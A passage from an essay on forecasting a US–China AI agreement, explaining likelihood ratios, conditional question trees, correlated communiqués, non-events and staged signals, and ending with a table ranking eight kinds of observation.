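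The estimates are also uncertain. Suppose the communiqué's ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1.3, the money's from 1.5 to 3, and the trial's from 3 to 8. Even if the three observations are independent, the forecast could then be anywhere from 19% to 62%. A forecaster should publish that range, or at least know it, before defending 39% against someone who says 30%.

Writing the estimates down early makes it harder to explain away evidence later. Once an inspection trial has taken place, a forecaster who never expected an agreement may decide that such trials were always likely and mean little. That may be true, but it would be hard to claim after putting the chance of a trial at 5% the year before.

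### Finding the observations worth waiting for

The joint model test has a lower ratio than the inspection trial, but it would move the forecast twice as much on average. Inspection trials are so rare that the absence of one is only weak evidence. A joint test is fairly likely in one case and fairly unlikely in the other, so it is informative whether or not it happens. A forecaster with time to follow only one question should probably follow the joint test.

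The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find the questions whose answers would most change a forecast. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked experts which nearer events would most change their forecast of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewers then supposed that one of these events had happened, or had not, and asked which later event would matter most in each case. The answers form a branching diagram.

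Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts. It produced 75 questions, and a small group of highly skilled forecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view. On average, the questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is promising, but it measures how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether they would have become more accurate.

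The first question in a tree for an AI agreement could be whether American and Chinese engineers will test the same model by the middle of 2027. If they do, the forecast rises to 13.6%, and the next question might be whether either country will let the other inspect a data centre. If an inspection then had a likelihood ratio of 3, because the joint test had already made it less surprising, the forecast would reach 32%. Without a joint test, asking about inspections is almost pointless, and the forecaster would do better to ask whether the talks will survive the next dispute over chips.

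People who disagree may need different trees. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people who were worried about AI with sceptics. The worried group thought it would learn most from progress in aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Treaty forecasters might split similarly. One who thinks cheating would be too easy should watch verification research, and one who thinks Washington will refuse any limit should watch Congress and the president.

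*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* recommends laying out such steps so that other people can put in their own probabilities. They may find that they agree about everything except one branch, or that they would divide the problem quite differently. In the second case, comparing final percentages would have hidden the real disagreement.

### Three communiqués from one set of talks

A forecaster who treats every communiqué as independent evidence could come to expect a treaty just because diplomats meet often. If each communiqué has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, three of them raise a 5% forecast to 8.3%. Ten raise it to 25%, which is more than the inspection trial would.

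Heuer warned that consistent reports make analysts confident even when the reports all come from the same place. ABC News and other sites carried the Associated Press's account of the September summit, but a reader who saw it five times still had only one report. Official statements can also repeat each other, though less obviously. At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to meet again in Shenzhen in November and in Miami in December, so an observer could already expect two more rounds of friendly language. The Associated Press also reported that they had extended their trade truce by only two months. The short extension gave both governments a reason to stay on good terms through the meetings, whatever they thought about AI.

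A forecaster can estimate how likely each new statement is given the earlier ones. After a first communiqué, a second may be 95% likely if an agreement is coming and 90% likely if not, a ratio of only 1.06. If a third has the same ratio, all three together raise the forecast from 5% to about 6.6%.

Treating the whole process as one observation is often simpler. A forecaster could ask how likely this autumn's events, including the ones that point the other way, would have been with and without an agreement coming. The Shenzhen meeting produced the talk of minimum guardrails, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also used the trip to oppose global regulation. If such mixed evidence was 50% likely with an agreement coming and 40% likely without one, it raises a 5% forecast to 6.2%.

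The number of items on a summit's list of results is a poor guide for a forecast. After the September meeting, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This agreement added an item to the list but didn't change what either country might accept.

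More information can also do harm if it only makes the forecaster more confident. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced racing tipsters predicted the results of past races from five pieces of information about each horse, and then from ten, twenty and forty. Their accuracy hardly changed, but they became much surer of themselves.

### When an expected event does not happen

Most people update their forecasts when something happens but forget to when it doesn't. In the example, a joint model test has a likelihood ratio of 3 if it takes place. If the deadline passes without one, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, and the forecast falls from 5% to 2.6%.

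The forecaster's two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, should average out to the current one. The forecaster puts the chance of a joint test at 22%, counting both the 5% of futures with an agreement and the 95% without one. The estimated chance of an agreement rises to 13.6% if the test happens and falls to 2.6% if it doesn't, and the weighted average is the original 5%. Someone who expects to be more hopeful next year whatever happens has either made a mistake in the estimates or should be more hopeful already.

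The worried group in the adversarial collaboration reasoned the same way about a different subject. One question was whether AI models would show certain dangerous capabilities by 2030. The group said it would be less worried if they did not, because that would mean years of progress without the danger appearing.

A missing event counts in full only if its deadline has passed and the forecaster would have heard about it had it happened. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing was due by November and has not visibly taken place. Suppose a publicly confirmed session was 70% likely if an agreement was coming and 60% likely if not. The absence of one is then 0.75 times as likely if an agreement is coming as if not (30% against 40%), which lowers a 5% forecast to 3.8%. If one of the governments later confirms a quiet session in November, the forecaster should undo that change. The names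 of the people who will staff the incident channel are also missing, as EconoTimes reported, but no government had promised to publish them by a certain date, so their absence deserves less weight.

### Old signals and staged ones

A signal from a previous government is weaker evidence about the current one, whose attitude may differ. Suppose half of all governments are willing to make an agreement, and that a willing government sends a certain signal 50% of the time and an unwilling one 10% of the time. The signal is then five times as likely from a willing government as from an unwilling one. Now suppose an election brings in a new government that has a 50% chance of keeping the old one's attitude and otherwise forms its attitude independently. The old government's signal is only twice as likely if the new government is willing as if it is unwilling.

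Xi's half of the 2024 nuclear statement was still some evidence of Chinese policy after Biden left office, because Xi still leads China. The American half was little evidence of Trump's position until November 2026, when AsiaOne reported Bessent's account of a broader agreement on military decisions. That account was mainly new evidence about Washington, because Beijing had accepted a similar principle two years earlier.

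Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a forecast to 2030 needs a discount for the scheduled change of president, but one to the end of 2028 doesn't.

Publishing a list of indicators can also make them less informative, because a government that knows observers are waiting for an inspection trial can arrange one at a data centre where it has nothing to hide. If such displays became common, a trial might be 15% likely even when no agreement was coming. The likelihood ratio for a trial would then fall from 5 to about 1.7, and seeing one would raise a 5% forecast of an agreement only to about 8%.

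Forecasters can reduce the risk of being misled by a staged inspection by writing down what a real trial would involve, for example that the visiting side chooses the site and gives little notice. They can also keep some indicators private. Indicators that are easier to stage become worthless sooner. But the problem is limited, because even a government that stages an inspection has to let foreigners in, and its officials learn how to host them.

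### A ranking and the case against it

The table at the end of this section ranks eight kinds of observation. Its ratios are rough judgments and apply to actions by the United States or China. The same action by Britain deserves less weight because an agreement between the two leading powers depends less on what Britain wants.

The general budgets of AI institutes deserve less weight than joint communiqués, although people usually take money more seriously than words. An AI institute is almost as useful to a government that expects a race as to one that expects a treaty, so its budget is weak evidence of which the government expects. A joint communiqué at least shows that rival governments accepted the same text. The order would reverse in a forecast of whether a country could help enforce an agreement, because an institute matters far more for that than any communiqué.

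The best argument against this ranking is that the strongest signals come too late to be useful. By the time two rivals are inspecting each other's data centres, their treaty negotiations will probably already be in the news. A speech can come earlier and matter more, as Kennedy's did in 1963. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. If that is right, routine meetings may help to cause an agreement even though they are weak evidence that one is coming.

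These are good reasons to watch the lower half of the table. A forecaster who hears a speech as surprising and specific as Kennedy's should raise its ratio and write down why, but not every speech deserves that much weight.

| Observation | Rough ratio | Why it ranks here | What would reverse it | Best case against this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint inspections** | 5 | A government that planned to cheat would risk exposing its plan | The host picks a site with nothing to hide | A trial that goes badly could turn both sides against a treaty |
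| **Ratified duties on AI** | 3 | The country has accepted an obligation that is slow to undo | Exemptions for the most advanced systems, or notice of withdrawal | Governments mostly ratify what they already do |
| **Cooperative spending** | 2 | The government would waste much of the money if its rival refused to take part | The only partners are allies, or the work mainly helps to enforce export controls | The sums may be too small for anyone to mind wasting them |
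| **Dated promises, once kept** | 1.5 | Observers can check them, and officials have to prepare | A missed date, which lowers the forecast | Governments set dates for things they were about to do anyway |
| **Specialist staff** | 1.3 | They are scarce, and a treaty would need some of them as inspectors | They leave, or move to work on weapons | They are just as useful at home without a treaty |
| **Communiqués** | 1.2 | Rival governments had to accept the same words | A text that is weaker than the previous one | A change in what leaders say can be the earliest clue |
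| **General institute budgets** | 1.1 | Governments want to test AI with or without an agreement | Money reserved for work with a rival | Without testers a government may be unable to agree to anything, so a closure would be bad news |
| **Renamings** | 1 | A new name costs almost nothing and suits either intention | A new task that comes with the name, such as resisting foreign regulation | Officials may choose a name that reveals what their leaders want to hear |
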